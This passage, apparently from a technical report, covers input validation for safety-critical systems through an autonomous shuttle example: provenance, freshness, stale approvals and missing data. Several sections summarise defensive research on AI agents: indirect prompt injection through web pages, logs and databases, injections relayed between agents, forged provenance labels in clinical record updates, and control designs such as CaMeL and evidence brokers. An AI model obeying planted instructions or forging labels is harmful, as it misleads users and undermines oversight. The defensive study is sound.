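- The namespace check compares the patient an update came from with the patient whose record it would change.

An update must pass all three checks. Chu and Islam decided against combining the results into a score, because strong evidence on one check could then make up for a violation on another.

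One experiment used real intensive-care records from 362 people and added artificial attacks. Some attacks inserted false facts directly, some brought them in through retrieved reference documents, and some copied values from another patient. Each of the 20 runs had about 29,000 updates, including about 1,090 attacks.

| Method | Attacks stopped | Genuine updates rejected per run |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 15.8 percent | 0 |
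| Anomaly detector | 23.6 percent | 1,386 |
| Provenance check alone | 59.9 percent | 0 |
| Contradiction check alone | 2.8 percent | 9.4 |
| Namespace check alone | 30.0 percent | 0 |
| All three checks | 90.5 percent | 9.4 |

The keyword filter and anomaly detector examined the wording of the updates, but most false updates read like ordinary records. The provenance check missed every value copied from another patient, because each had an authoritative label that was correct for the original patient. Binding each update to the patient it described made it possible to catch these values.

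Every attack that passed all three checks had a forged label. In the main test, the checks stopped all the attacks delivered through retrieved documents, but only because those documents were labeled as reference material. When Chu and Islam repeated the test with those labels changed to "authoritative", 92.9 percent of these attacks passed the checks, and the share of all attacks stopped fell to 62.6 percent.

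The contradiction check was a weak backup. Over the 20 runs, it stopped 144 attacks that neither of the other checks would have caught, but it caused all 187 rejections of genuine updates. All 187 involved amiodarone and digoxin, two heart drugs that doctors sometimes prescribe together while reducing the digoxin dose. The rejections were only 0.033 percent of all genuine updates, but about a third of those that named either drug. Chu and Islam recommend sending such updates to a clinician instead of silently rejecting them.

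The 90.5 percent figure is weak evidence of how the software would perform in a hospital, because Chu and Islam generated the attacks and the labels themselves and ran no language model. They also gave the namespace check a trustworthy record of which patient each update came from. A hospital would have to establish that record through authenticated sessions or signed messages. The test with false labels is more informative because it shows how reliable an unauthenticated label is once someone has a reason to forge it.

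### Having a trusted program collect the evidence

A system can avoid depending on labels written by others if a trusted program collects the evidence itself. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tested this approach with EvidenceNet, which oversees AI agents that change router settings. Each agent controls only part of the network, so it cannot tell whether a change has worked everywhere.

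Before EvidenceNet accepts a job as complete, a program called the evidence broker collects a fixed list of observations. For each, it records the request, the router, the command, the time and a hash of the output, a short fingerprint that changes if the output does. The agents cannot create or edit these records. EvidenceNet then checks that each record matches its request and came from the right router.

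The researchers replayed one successful run from each of three tasks three times under each condition, for nine sets of evidence per condition. They compared EvidenceNet with a method that examined only the content of the observations. Both accepted all nine clean sets. When the observations came from the wrong router, the content-only method accepted all nine and EvidenceNet accepted none. The results were the same when they substituted one record for another.

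The network was working properly in both tests, so the content-only method happened to give the right result. It also accepted all nine sets of outdated evidence after the network developed a fault.

Zhang and colleagues also asked two language models to review 24 sets of evidence with visible defects, such as a monitoring summary presented as raw output from a device. Both models accepted all 24 sets, while a short program rejected them all, although the researchers had written it to find the four types of defect in the test. When designers can state exactly what a valid origin looks like, ordinary code is better suited to the check than a language model.

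The tests were small, and all assumed an honest broker and truthful routers. They show that EvidenceNet can detect the misuse of genuine records, but not that it can detect false ones.

### When the source itself is wrong

A valid signature proves only that someone used the key. A faulty sensor's wrong readings still carry valid signatures, and a thief who has copied the key can sign messages too. An attacker who controls the sensor's software can make it sign anything without copying the key.

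A signature can only reveal changes made after signing. In many systems, a gateway collects readings from simple sensors and signs them. If someone altered a reading between the sensor and the gateway, the gateway would sign the altered value.

Designers can reduce the harm by giving each source only the authority it needs and making keys quick to withdraw. Zhang and colleagues recommend independent observations for critical facts. These help only if the sources are unlikely to fail together. For example, two radars running the same faulty software may well give the same wrong distance.

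### Text that may inform but not command

A genuine web page or email can contain instructions that someone other than the sender has planted in the text. Authenticating the sender does not protect a language-model agent from this attack, which is called indirect prompt injection.

Blocking all outside text would make the agent useless. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their boss. The page has to influence the body of the email, but it should not affect who receives it. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), the danger of a piece of text likewise depends on what it influences as well as what it contains.

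*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses the example of an error log from a software test. The log may identify the file that failed, but it should not be able to mark a change as approved. A schema cannot make this distinction. In the paper's design, trusted code can release a value from the log for use in a tool call, but each release is valid for only one field. The design also tracks influence on the agent's choices. If the log led the model to pick a certain tool, that choice counts as coming from the log, even if the tool's name is on a trusted list. In 400 test episodes, coding agents completed 231 tasks safely, and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action.

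### What origin tracking gains and costs

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) divides an agent's work between two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. The other processes untrusted text but cannot use tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software that runs the program tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it, then checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. Planted text can still change a value, such as a sentence in a summary, but it cannot add a step to the program.

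Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. In their example, one agent reads a database, and a coordinating agent puts a summary of the results into its instructions to a messaging agent. The messaging agent treats everything it receives from the coordinator as a trusted request, including any instructions planted in the database. Each agent follows its own rules, but the record of where the text came from is lost along the way.

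Multi-CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The software blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Data sent through the data channel keeps its tags and never reaches the agent that plans the work.

The researchers tested five models on 949 tasks with planted instructions. On average, the attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0 percent with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models. The attack success rate fell from 36.1 percent to zero for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6 percent to zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks, adapted to the target, might still succeed against GPT-5.5. A structural rule is useful here because it does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

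On a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the reductions were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Agents completed fewer tasks partly because the planning model must write its program before it sees any of the data. The researchers had to add a description of each tool's output so that the model could plan for it.

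More precise rules may recover some of the lost work. Fan and colleagues' system, PACT, gives each part of a tool call a role, such as "target" for an email address or "content" for the body, and sets a different trust requirement for each role. On three models, PACT and CaMeL both stopped every attack in the test, but PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks than CaMeL, though 4 to 13 points fewer than an unprotected agent. Fan and colleagues attribute PACT's advantage over CaMeL to checking each part of a call separately. However, *CaMeLoT* describes CaMeL's policies as also receiving the tags for each part, so a carefully written CaMeL policy might match some of that gain.

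PACT's main weakness is working out where values came from. On 20 real tools, its automatic method identified the origin correctly 77.4 percent of the time. When the origin is unclear, the method assigns the less trusted one, which is safer but blocks more legitimate work.

Tags also tend to accumulate. If a model reads ten documents and uses one, a cautious system marks the result with all ten origins, and a single untrusted document may then block a harmless action. *Sightline* (2026) calls the unnecessary tags "label creep" and tries to remove them by estimating which inputs affected the result. In its tests, a policy using the reduced tags still blocked all 34 attack calls. But the estimate can be wrong, and removing a tag that mattered could lead to a false acceptance.

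### Checking the rows a decision reads

A system may label nearly all its data and still make a decision without any suitable evidence. In *Empty Intersection*, Jeon (2026) examined a saved copy of one organization's database, which had 194,620 rows. Two of the system's routines checked whether a correction it had made to the data had worked. Both reported success, although the 32 rows they read contained no observations, only data the system had generated itself.

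Jeon tested three remedies on the copy:

- A wider set of provenance labels raised the share of rows that Jeon could classify from 36.1 to 98.4 percent. Neither decision changed.
- A single entry point that refused data from unknown producers would have blocked 3,070 rows. None of the 32 was among them, so again neither decision changed.
- A filter that let the two routines read only observations changed both verdicts from "pass" to "undetermined", because it left them with nothing to read.

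The wider labels had no effect because the routines never read any of the newly classified rows. The original labels already covered the 32 rows behind the decisions and correctly showed that the system had calculated them, but the routines did not check the labels. A coverage figure could not have revealed the problem because 32 rows were too few to affect it much. Even if all of them had lacked a label, coverage could still have been 99.98 percent.

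The system therefore has to check the provenance of the inputs to each decision. Before the shuttle's braking software uses a value for the gap, it has to check whether that value is a measurement or an estimate that the software produced earlier. Knowing that 98 percent of the day's readings came from authenticated sensors is not enough.

The check must also cover the right rows. One of Jeon's routines was meant to verify 45 newly written rows but read none of them. Correct labels would not have fixed this, because the routine sorted the data by time and read the latest eight rows, while the first row it needed was in position 69,789.

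The study has serious limits. It covers two decisions in one anonymised system that outsiders cannot inspect. Jeon, an independent researcher, proposed the labels and entry point and also tested them. The whole database contained no observations, so no labelling scheme could have supplied the routines with any. The study shows that high coverage can coexist with unsupported decisions, but it does not show how often this happens or whether the filter would work well on a database that contained real measurements.

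### When the origin is missing

Jeon could not trace the 3,070 blocked rows to any producer, which raises the question of how a system should treat data with no recorded origin. SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistics, has codes for the status of a value, such as "estimated" or "provisional". Jeon objects that it lets users read a missing status as "normal" and has no code for an unknown status.

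SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) still allows users to assume code A, "normal value", when a value has no status and the status field is not mandatory. Its description of code A adds that users can usually assume the source agency has sufficient confidence in the value. Users may therefore take a blank field to mean that the agency is confident in the value, even though nobody has said so.

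Jeon's other criticism is out of date because it relies on the 2019 version of the list. The November 2025 version added a code for an unknown status and another for data from an outside organization that supplied no status. The default still applies when a sender leaves the field blank.

The default is convenient for a statistics office that publishes thousands of ordinary figures and marks only the exceptions, but it is a poor choice for a system that acts on each value automatically. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with language-model agents. If a tool's result has no label, the system marks its origin as unknown and lets the agent keep using the result. When an action later depends on that origin, the system tries to establish the origin through an approved procedure and blocks the action if it can't.

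The shuttle's input contract can follow the same rule by requiring an origin field and allowing "unknown" as a value. A reading of unknown origin might be acceptable on the passenger display, but the validator should not let it cancel an obstacle.

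## Checking that an input is still current

A reading can come from the right radar and carry a valid signature but still be too old to use, because someone has replayed a recording of it or a busy network has delivered it late. The validator therefore needs the time the sensor took the measurement and the maximum age allowed for that decision.

### Four times for one reading

A reading is measured, sent, received and used at different times. Suppose the shuttle's radar measures the gap at 0 ms and sends the message at 10 ms, and the braking computer receives it at 15 ms and uses it at 40 ms. The network took only 5 ms, but the reading is 40 ms old when the computer uses it, and at 15 m/s the shuttle has travelled 0.6 m in that time.

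The validator should calculate a reading's age from the time of measurement, because counting from arrival misses any delay inside the radar. Suppose the radar's software falls behind and holds each reading for 200 ms before sending it. The reading is then 230 ms old at use, and the true gap is 3.45 m shorter than the reported one, but a validator that counts from arrival still calculates an age of 25 ms.

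The validator should also calculate a reading's age at the moment of use, because a reading that was fresh on arrival grows older in memory. If the radar stops sending, no message arrives to trigger a check, and the software could keep using the last reading indefinitely.

### What each freshness check detects

A sender can add several kinds of value to a message to help the receiver judge whether it is current, but has to include them in the signed part.

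| Value in the message | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp (time of measurement) | Delay and replay beyond the age limit; reordering, if the validator remembers the last timestamp | Replay within the limit, if the validator remembers nothing; loss, unless readings are due at regular times |
| Sequence number | Replay and reordering; loss, once a later message arrives | A delay that affects every message equally |
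| One-time value | Replay | Delay, reordering and loss |
| Expiry time | Use after the expiry time, whether through delay or replay | Replay before the expiry time, reordering and loss |

Sequence numbers can make inputs look current when a queue has delayed them. If every message arrives two seconds late, the numbers still run 501, 502, 503, and nothing appears to be missing. By the time each reading arrives, a vehicle moving at 15 m/s has travelled 30 m.

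A one-time value, or nonce, is a value that the receiver accepts only once. If the receiver chooses the nonce, it can also check when a reply was signed. For example, the braking computer can send the radar a random number and require the radar to include it in a signed reply. If the reply arrives within 30 ms, the radar must have signed it during those 30 ms, and the computer can check this using only its own clock. This takes an extra message for each reading, and it doesn't prove that the measurement in the reply is new.

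An expiry time lets the sender decide how long an input stays valid, whereas a timestamp leaves that decision to the receiver. A timestamp is usually better for sensor readings because receivers such as the passenger display and the brakes can tolerate readings of different ages. An expiry time suits permissions because the person who grants a permission should decide how long it lasts.

EN 50159, a European standard for safety-related communication on railways, divides message faults into seven types. The table pairs each with common defences.

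| Fault | What happens | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An old message arrives again | Sequence number or timestamp |
| Deletion | A message disappears | Sequence number |
| Insertion | An extra message appears | Sequence number and source identifier |
| Resequencing | Messages arrive in the wrong order | Sequence number or timestamp |
| Corruption | The contents change | Checksum or authentication code |
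| Delay | A message arrives too late | Timestamp and timeout |
| Masquerade | An impostor sends the message | Cryptographic authentication |

No single defence covers the whole list, so a reasonable combination for the shuttle is a timestamp, a sequence number and an authentication code on every message, plus a timeout in the braking computer to detect when messages stop.

### Clock errors, restarts and re-stamped readings

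A timestamp gives a reading's age accurately only if the sender's and receiver's clocks agree. If the radar's clock and the braking computer's clock may differ by up to 20 ms, a reading that appears to be 80 ms old may really be 100 ms old. The validator should therefore subtract this uncertainty from its age limit. The shuttle also has to synchronise its clocks regularly because they drift. A clock that runs 50 parts per million slow falls 20 ms behind in 400 seconds.

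A timestamp from the future is also a warning sign. If the radar's clock is an hour ahead, its readings will seem fresh for an hour after they should have expired. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling AI agents that change computer infrastructure, accepts evidence only if its age is at least zero and at most the limit. On the shuttle, the lower bound would have to be −20 ms, because normal clock error can put a new reading's timestamp slightly in the future.

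Some programmers avoid clock adjustments by using a monotonic clock, which counts steadily upwards. This works within one device, but two devices' monotonic clocks may have started at different times, so He and Yu warn that software cannot simply subtract one clock's reading from the other's.

Restarts complicate sequence number checks. A radar that sends 20 messages a second reaches number 576,000 after eight hours. If its count then restarts from zero and the validator accepts only higher numbers, the validator will reject every reading for the next eight hours. If the validator instead accepts any return to zero, an attacker can replay a recording of an earlier start-up. A better solution is to add a session number that the radar keeps in permanent memory and increases at each restart.

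Short counters have a similar weakness. An 8-bit counter has 256 values, so at 20 messages a second it repeats every 12.8 seconds, and a message recorded 12.8 seconds earlier has the same number as the next valid message. At the same rate, a 32-bit counter takes almost seven years to repeat.

The validator can restart too, and it may then lose its record of which one-time values it has already accepted. He and Yu's prototype therefore keeps this record in persistent storage. Combining one-time values with expiry times keeps that storage small, because the validator can delete a value once the message that carried it has expired.

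None of these measures detects a sensor that resends an old value with a new timestamp. This can happen if the radar's measuring circuit freezes while its communication software keeps running. Every 50 ms, the software takes the last measured gap from memory, adds the current time and the next sequence number, and signs the result. A gateway can cause the same fault if it stores readings and timestamps them when it forwards them.

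Ideally, the measuring circuit itself supplies the timestamp, along with a counter that advances only when the circuit completes a new measurement. If the sensor can't do this, the validator can look for repeated values, because new readings vary with noise. Suppose the shuttle is following another vehicle at a constant distance, the random error has a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the radar reports in steps of 1 cm. Two successive readings will match about 1.4 percent of the time, but five in a row will match only about 7 times in 100 million. However, five readings take 200 ms to arrive, so this check may come too late for braking.

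### Age of information

Network engineers use the term "age of information" for how out of date a receiver's knowledge is. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it at time t as

Δ(t) = t − u(t),

where u(t) is the timestamp of the freshest update received so far. The age rises steadily between updates and drops when a newer one arrives, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw.

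In the shuttle, readings arrive every 50 ms and are 15 ms old on arrival. The age of the latest reading climbs from 15 ms to 65 ms before the next one arrives, with an average of 40 ms. Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides (2015) proposed the term "peak age" for the age just before an update arrives, in *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management*. A safety limit has to accommodate the peak, because the software may read the value at that moment.

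Latency measures how long one message takes to arrive, so a network can have low latency and still leave the receiver with old information. Yates and colleagues give a formula for the average age in a simple queue, where updates arrive at random, each takes a random time to transmit, and the network sends them in order:

average age = s × (1 + 1/ρ + ρ²/(1 − ρ)).

Here s is the average transmission time and ρ is the load, the share of the time that the network is busy. With a transmission time of 10 ms, the formula and the standard result for delay give these figures:

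| Load | Updates per second | Average delay per update | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 10 | 11 ms | 110 ms |
| 53 percent | 53 | 21 ms | 35 ms |
| 90 percent | 90 | 100 ms | 102 ms |

The average age of the receiver's information is lowest at a load of about 53 percent. At 10 percent load, updates travel quickly but are too infrequent, while at 90 percent they are frequent but spend most of their time in the queue. An engineer who minimised latency would send as few updates as possible and leave the receiver with very old information.

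*Trading Throughput for Freshness* (2021) points out that dropping a message may clear the way for a newer one, and therefore treats freshness as a property of the whole connection rather than of each message. In Yates and colleagues' model, replacing the update waiting to be sent with a newer one cuts the average age at 90 percent load from 102 ms to about 25 ms.

The shuttle can apply this by storing only the latest gap reading instead of a queue of them, because each new reading makes the last one unnecessary. It should not treat every message this way, since a door-sensor update must not overwrite a passenger's request for an emergency stop.

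### Setting an age budget

An age budget is the greatest age at which a reading may still be used for a decision. Engineers can derive it from the harm that an old reading does. Suppose the shuttle's braking calculation can tolerate an error of 1.5 m in the gap because of staleness, with a separate allowance for sensor noise. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, the gap changes by 1.5 m in

1.5 m ÷ 15 m/s = 0.1 s = 100 ms.

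Subtracting 20 ms for clock uncertainty leaves a limit of 80 ms on the age the validator calculates. If the vehicle ahead started braking at 6 m/s² just after the measurement, the braking would add only 0.03 m to the error over 100 ms, so the simple division is accurate enough here.

The normal peak age of 65 ms is within the limit. If one reading is lost, the peak rises to 115 ms, which exceeds it. Faster transmission alone can't solve this, because the age after a loss would still reach 100 ms even if readings arrived instantly. If the network loses 1 percent of readings at random, the age will be over the limit for about 25 seconds in every hour of driving at this closing speed, on roughly 700 occasions. Taking a reading every 30 ms would lower the peak after one loss to 75 ms, as long as the extra messages didn't congest the network.

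The budget changes with the closing speed:

| Closing speed | Time for the gap to change by 1.5 m | Limit after clock uncertainty | Lost readings in a row it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 750 ms | 730 ms | 13 |
| 5 m/s | 300 ms | 280 ms | 4 |
| 10 m/s | 150 ms | 130 ms | 1 |
| 15 m/s | 100 ms | 80 ms | 0 |
| 20 m/s | 75 ms | 55 ms | Too strict even with no losses |

A fixed timeout can't suit all of these speeds. At 2 m/s, a timeout of 80 ms would reject the old reading after a single loss, even though the gap could have changed by only about 0.25 m. A timeout of 730 ms would be reasonable at that speed, but at 15 m/s it could allow an error of more than 11 m. The last row also shows that the limit has to depend on the closing speed, not just the shuttle's own speed. If the shuttle travels at 15 m/s towards a cyclist approaching at 5 m/s, the gap closes at 20 m/s, and the shuttle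 needs either more frequent readings or a lower speed.

The closing speed is also an input, and if its value is too low, the age limit will be too long. A cautious design calculates closing speed by adding the shuttle's speed, measured at the wheels, to the highest speed expected of anyone ahead. It also sets a maximum age for when the shuttle is barely moving, because a pedestrian can still step in front of it.

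The harm from using an old input isn't always proportional to its age. Yates and colleagues note that, in a common model of control systems, the error from old information levels off if the system is stable but grows exponentially if it is unstable. For example, a well-regulated room stays near its usual temperature even when the last reading is old, but a robot balancing on two wheels can fall soon after its readings stop. For the robot, doubling the age of the last reading may far more than double the error.

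Age can also be a poor guide when a sensor reports only changes. An hour-old message that a door is closed may still be accurate if the sensor would have reported the door opening. But a broken sensor also sends nothing, so these sensors should regularly send a message confirming that they are working, and the age limit should apply to that message.

### Between the check and the action

An input can be current when the validator checks it but out of date by the time the system acts. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Language-model agents are particularly prone to it because they often take several seconds to choose an action.

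*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 open-source browser agents on nine purpose-built pages and five real websites. In one case, the user tells the agent to buy a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, but the price changes to $700 before the agent clicks. All 10 agents failed every case in which a value changed or a time limit ran out. Three withstood changes to the page's layout because they selected buttons through the page's code instead of by screen position.

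The researchers then added a monitor to one of the agents. It records changes to the page while the agent is planning, and software checks that record immediately before the agent acts. If the software finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Without the monitor, the agent failed all 14 cases. Instructing the agent to watch for changes made no measurable difference. With the monitor, it did not fail in any of 10 runs of each case, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

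That result covers only one agent and 14 cases, and it measures actions taken on changed pages, not tasks completed. Harmless changes, such as new advertisements, can also trigger the monitor. About 0.13 seconds still passed between the check and the click, compared with about 10 seconds of planning.

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined tasks in which an agent uses several tools in turn, such as reading a calendar and then adding a meeting. They judged that 56 of 66 tasks would be vulnerable to a change between one step and the next. Combining two tool calls into a single operation cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in one test environment. However, all three of their defences together only reduced the share of runs with a vulnerable sequence from 12 to 8 percent. One weak point was their automatic detector, which found only 14 percent of the vulnerable sequences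 in the agent's own plans.

A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, listed just two papers on this problem, so the evidence about agents is still limited.

Checking later makes the gap smaller, but closing it requires the target system to check and act in one step. For example, an agent could send a database an update that changes a speed limit only if the record is still at version 17. If someone has changed the record, the database rejects the update. Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could offer something similar by accepting a click along with a condition that must still hold.

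The shuttle cannot freeze the road in this way. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI* that a robot's surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so a correctly chosen target may be out of date before the robot reaches for it. The shuttle must include this delay in its age budget. If the brakes respond 30 ms after the check, a reading that was 80 ms old at the check will be 110 ms old when it takes effect. The validator must either lower its limit to 50 ms or check again at the last moment, when a newer reading may be available.

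### Approvals that go out of date

Permission to act can go out of date just as a reading can. Koch (2026) writes in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, "An approval can be authentic yet stale." For instance, an engineer might approve a software update for the shuttle, and an agent might then change one of the update's files. The signature on the approval is still valid, but the engineer never approved the new version.

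Koch's design ties each approval to a hash of the exact item approved and to the policy in force at the time. Just before the update takes effect, the system checks that both still match, that nobody has withdrawn the approval, and that nobody has used it before. The design also records what each piece of evidence depends on, which allows distinctions that a time limit alone couldn't make. For example, a new compiler would invalidate tests of the compiled software, even if they finished a minute earlier, but not the approval of the requirements.

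He and Yu's *Cognitive Admission Control* uses time limits as well as checks on the current state. Before an agent can switch a database to a backup copy, for example, it may need evidence that the copy is up to date and that the old database has stopped accepting changes. If all the evidence is fresh, the system issues a single-use certificate, which expires no later than the first piece of evidence to expire. If one observation is good for 30 seconds and another for five minutes, the agent has at most 30 seconds from the time of the shorter-lived observation to use the certificate. It therefore makes sense to collect the shortest-lived evidence last. *Before Agents Act* (2026), which builds on the design, likewise gives each evidence requirement its own validity period.

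When evidence is stale, He and Yu's system returns "unknown", its equivalent of the verdict "undetermined", and requests a new observation.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) adds a way to cancel many certificates at once. Each certificate carries a number called a revocation epoch. If operators discover a problem, they raise the current epoch, and the system refuses every certificate with a lower one. Just before acting, the system also compares the target's current state with the evidence behind the certificate. If it can't obtain the latest epoch, it refuses high-risk actions.

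These designs have had only limited tests:

- Koch tested whether the software followed its own rules in prepared scenarios, but reports no results from live use.
- He and Yu ran 390 trials of *Cognitive Admission Control* on a local prototype. It completed 120 actions and caused no harm as they had modelled it. A simpler method with live policy checks completed just as many, but it accepted evidence from sources that shared a fault.
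- They tested *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* on one workstation with simulated targets. Checking a certificate's signature and revocation number typically took 0.15 ms, and a new revocation number reached the programs that needed it within 12.4 ms in 95 percent of cases. They did not report separately how well the comparison with the target's current state worked.

The timings suggest that a last-moment check can run without noticeably slowing an agent. None of the three tests measured how often such checks would prevent harm in ordinary use, or how often they would block an action that was still safe.

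## Handling missing and contradictory data

The checks described so far need an input to examine, but sometimes the input is missing or several inputs contradict each other. If the shuttle's lidar stops sending data, or its radar and lidar report different gaps, the braking software still has to decide what to do.

### Why a value is missing

A blank in the shuttle's data can have at least five causes, and each calls for a different response.

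| Status | What happened | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | A message was due and never came | The lidar's cable has come loose | Use another source and report the fault |
| Late | The message came after its age budget ran out | A busy network held it up | Log it, but don't brake on it |
| Empty | The message came without a required value | Status "measuring", but no gap | Reject the message as malformed |
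| Not applicable | There was no value to send | Status "no target" | Accept it as a report about the road |
| Withheld | The sender has the value but won't share it | Another company's vehicle keeps its route private | Do without it, since asking again won't help |

Many programs store all five as the same blank value, which permanently erases the difference. The most dangerous confusion on the shuttle is between "not applicable" and "absent". "No target" means that a working lidar scanned the road and detected nothing. An absent message gives no information about the road, so the verdict should be "undetermined". Software that treats the two alike may let the shuttle keep driving when a loose cable has cut off the lidar's messages.

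### When the absence depends on the value

Before filling a gap in the data, engineers need to know why the gap is there. Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme that Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Data are missing at random if the chance of losing a value depends only on the data the system has recorded, and missing not at random if that chance depends on the lost value itself even after accounting for the recorded data.

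Suppose that rain makes the lidar lose 40 percent of its readings at any distance, and that the shuttle records when it is raining. Gaps in traffic may be shorter in rain because vehicles bunch up, so the lost readings may differ from the day's average. But among readings taken in rain, the lost ones are no different from the rest, so the data are missing at random, and an engineer can estimate the lost readings from those that arrived in rain.

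Now suppose that strong reflections from nearby obstacles overload the lidar. To keep the arithmetic simple, let half of the true gaps be 10 m and half 50 m, and let the lidar lose 40 percent of the 10 m readings and none of the others. The true average is 30 m, but the average of the readings that arrive is

(0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 50) ÷ 0.8 = 35 m.

If the software fills each blank with 35 m, it will overestimate the distance by 25 m every time, because every lost reading was 10 m. The shuttle needs 18.75 m to stop, so the filled-in value will indicate enough room when there is too little.

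Collecting more lidar data would not help, since the new data would lack the same readings. The lidar's own readings cannot show which kind of loss is occurring, but a second sensor sometimes can. If the radar tends to measure short distances when the lidar returns no reading, the missing reading is evidence of a nearby obstacle, and the software should treat it as a warning. This works only if the radar doesn't lose the same readings.

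An attacker who can block messages makes matters worse, because they will block the ones that would have made the shuttle stop.

### Filling the gap or refusing to

When a value is missing, designers have five main choices.

**Holding the last value** takes almost no computation and suits quantities that change slowly, such as battery temperature. It is a poor choice for the gap to an obstacle, because at 15 m/s the held value overstates the gap by another 0.75 m with each missed reading.

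**Predicting from a model** accounts for the change that the software can calculate. If the last gap was 30 m and the closing speed is 15 m/s, the software predicts a gap of 28.5 m after 0.1 seconds. The prediction is wrong when something unexpected happens. The table shows the prediction error if the vehicle ahead starts braking at 6 m/s² just after the last reading, alongside the error from holding the last value while the closing speed stays constant.

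| Time since the last reading | Error from holding | Error from predicting, if the vehicle ahead brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.5 m | 0.03 m |
| 0.5 s | 7.5 m | 0.75 m |
| 1 s | 15 m | 3 m |

Neither method can reveal a pedestrian who steps out after the last reading.

**Statistical imputation** estimates a missing value from other values recorded at the same time, using relationships found in past data. Its usual fault is false precision. For example, if a vehicle needs 18.75 m to stop and the software estimates the missing gap as 21 m, the gap appears long enough. But if the estimate has a standard deviation of 2 m and its errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 13 percent chance that the gap is too short. Multiple imputation shows this risk by drawing many plausible values and running the decision on each. Imputation assumes that past relationships still hold, and the usual methods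 also assume that the data are missing at random.

**A model trained for fewer inputs** removes the need to fill in missing values. Engineers might train a separate model for every combination of a system's three sensors, which takes seven models. Ten inputs would take 1,023, so engineers often train a single model while randomly hiding some of its inputs. This prepares the model for random losses, but it may still do badly if fog disables the camera and lidar together and the training never hid both.

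**Refusal** is the right choice when no substitute is accurate enough for the decision. The validator then returns "undetermined".

A system can combine these methods. Holding the last value may be enough for the passenger display for a second or two, while braking requires a prediction for the first fraction of a second and a refusal after that.

### Marks, error bars and expiry dates

A substituted value looks the same as a measured one unless the software marks it. The mark should record how the software produced the value and when the last real measurement took place. NASA recommends reporting invalid data and the action taken, because this can alert operators to a developing problem. If a shuttle replaces a failing lidar's readings with predictions and doesn't report it, the shuttle will appear to be working normally until it can no longer make those predictions.

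Marking a value as estimated also prevents false agreement between sensors. Suppose the lidar returns no data and the software fills in its gap reading from the radar's. A later check that compares the "lidar" and radar readings will always find that they agree, even when the radar is wrong. The check passes vacuously because there is only one measurement.

The uncertainty attached to a substitute should grow with time. Suppose the last gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the closing speed has one of 0.5 m/s, and the obstacle's unknown acceleration has one of 2 m/s². If these errors are independent and the acceleration stays constant, the standard deviation of the predicted gap after t seconds is

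σ(t) = √(0.3² + (0.5t)² + (½ × 2 × t²)²).

This gives a standard deviation of 0.30 m after 0.1 seconds, 0.46 m after half a second, 1.2 m after one second and 4.1 m after two. If the braking calculation can accept at most 0.5 m, the prediction must expire after about 0.54 seconds. That is longer than the age limit for a raw reading, because the prediction already accounts for the known closing speed. A shorter limit may still be necessary to detect new obstacles.

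The expiry time has to run from the last real measurement. Otherwise each new prediction resets it, just as a new timestamp makes an old reading look recent.

### How many readings an estimator can lose

For some systems, it is known exactly how many readings a Kalman filter can lose before its expected error grows without limit. The Kalman filter is a standard method of estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings. At each step, it predicts the next value from a model. When a reading arrives, the filter corrects the prediction, and it corrects more if the prediction was uncertain.

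In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues assume that each reading arrives independently with probability λ. They treat a reading that is long delayed as lost, because control needs data in time. They show that when a reading doesn't arrive, the best estimate is the filter's prediction.

In the scalar case, which has a single unknown quantity, that quantity is multiplied by a factor a at each step and receives some random noise. If a is 1.2, an uncorrected error grows by 20 percent per step, as it might in a robot balancing on two wheels. Let P be the variance of the prediction error (the square of its standard deviation) and q the variance of the noise added at each step. After a lost reading, P becomes a²P + q. Even if every reading that arrived were perfect and wiped out the accumulated error, the average would still follow

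new average of P ≥ (1 − λ) × a² × old average of P + q.

The average can stay bounded only if (1 − λ)a² is less than 1, which means

λ > 1 − 1/a².

Sinopoli and colleagues prove that in the scalar case this condition is also sufficient. For a = 1.2 the threshold is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 31 percent. For a = 1.25, the value in their example, it is 36 percent.

The expected error can be infinite even while readings keep arriving, because long runs of losses, though rare, make the error very large. Ten losses in a row multiply the variance by 1.44¹⁰, or about 38. Below the threshold, as runs get longer, the variance they produce grows faster than their probability falls.

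Being just above the threshold is not much comfort either. The same formula gives a minimum for the long-run average of P, shown here for a = 1.2:

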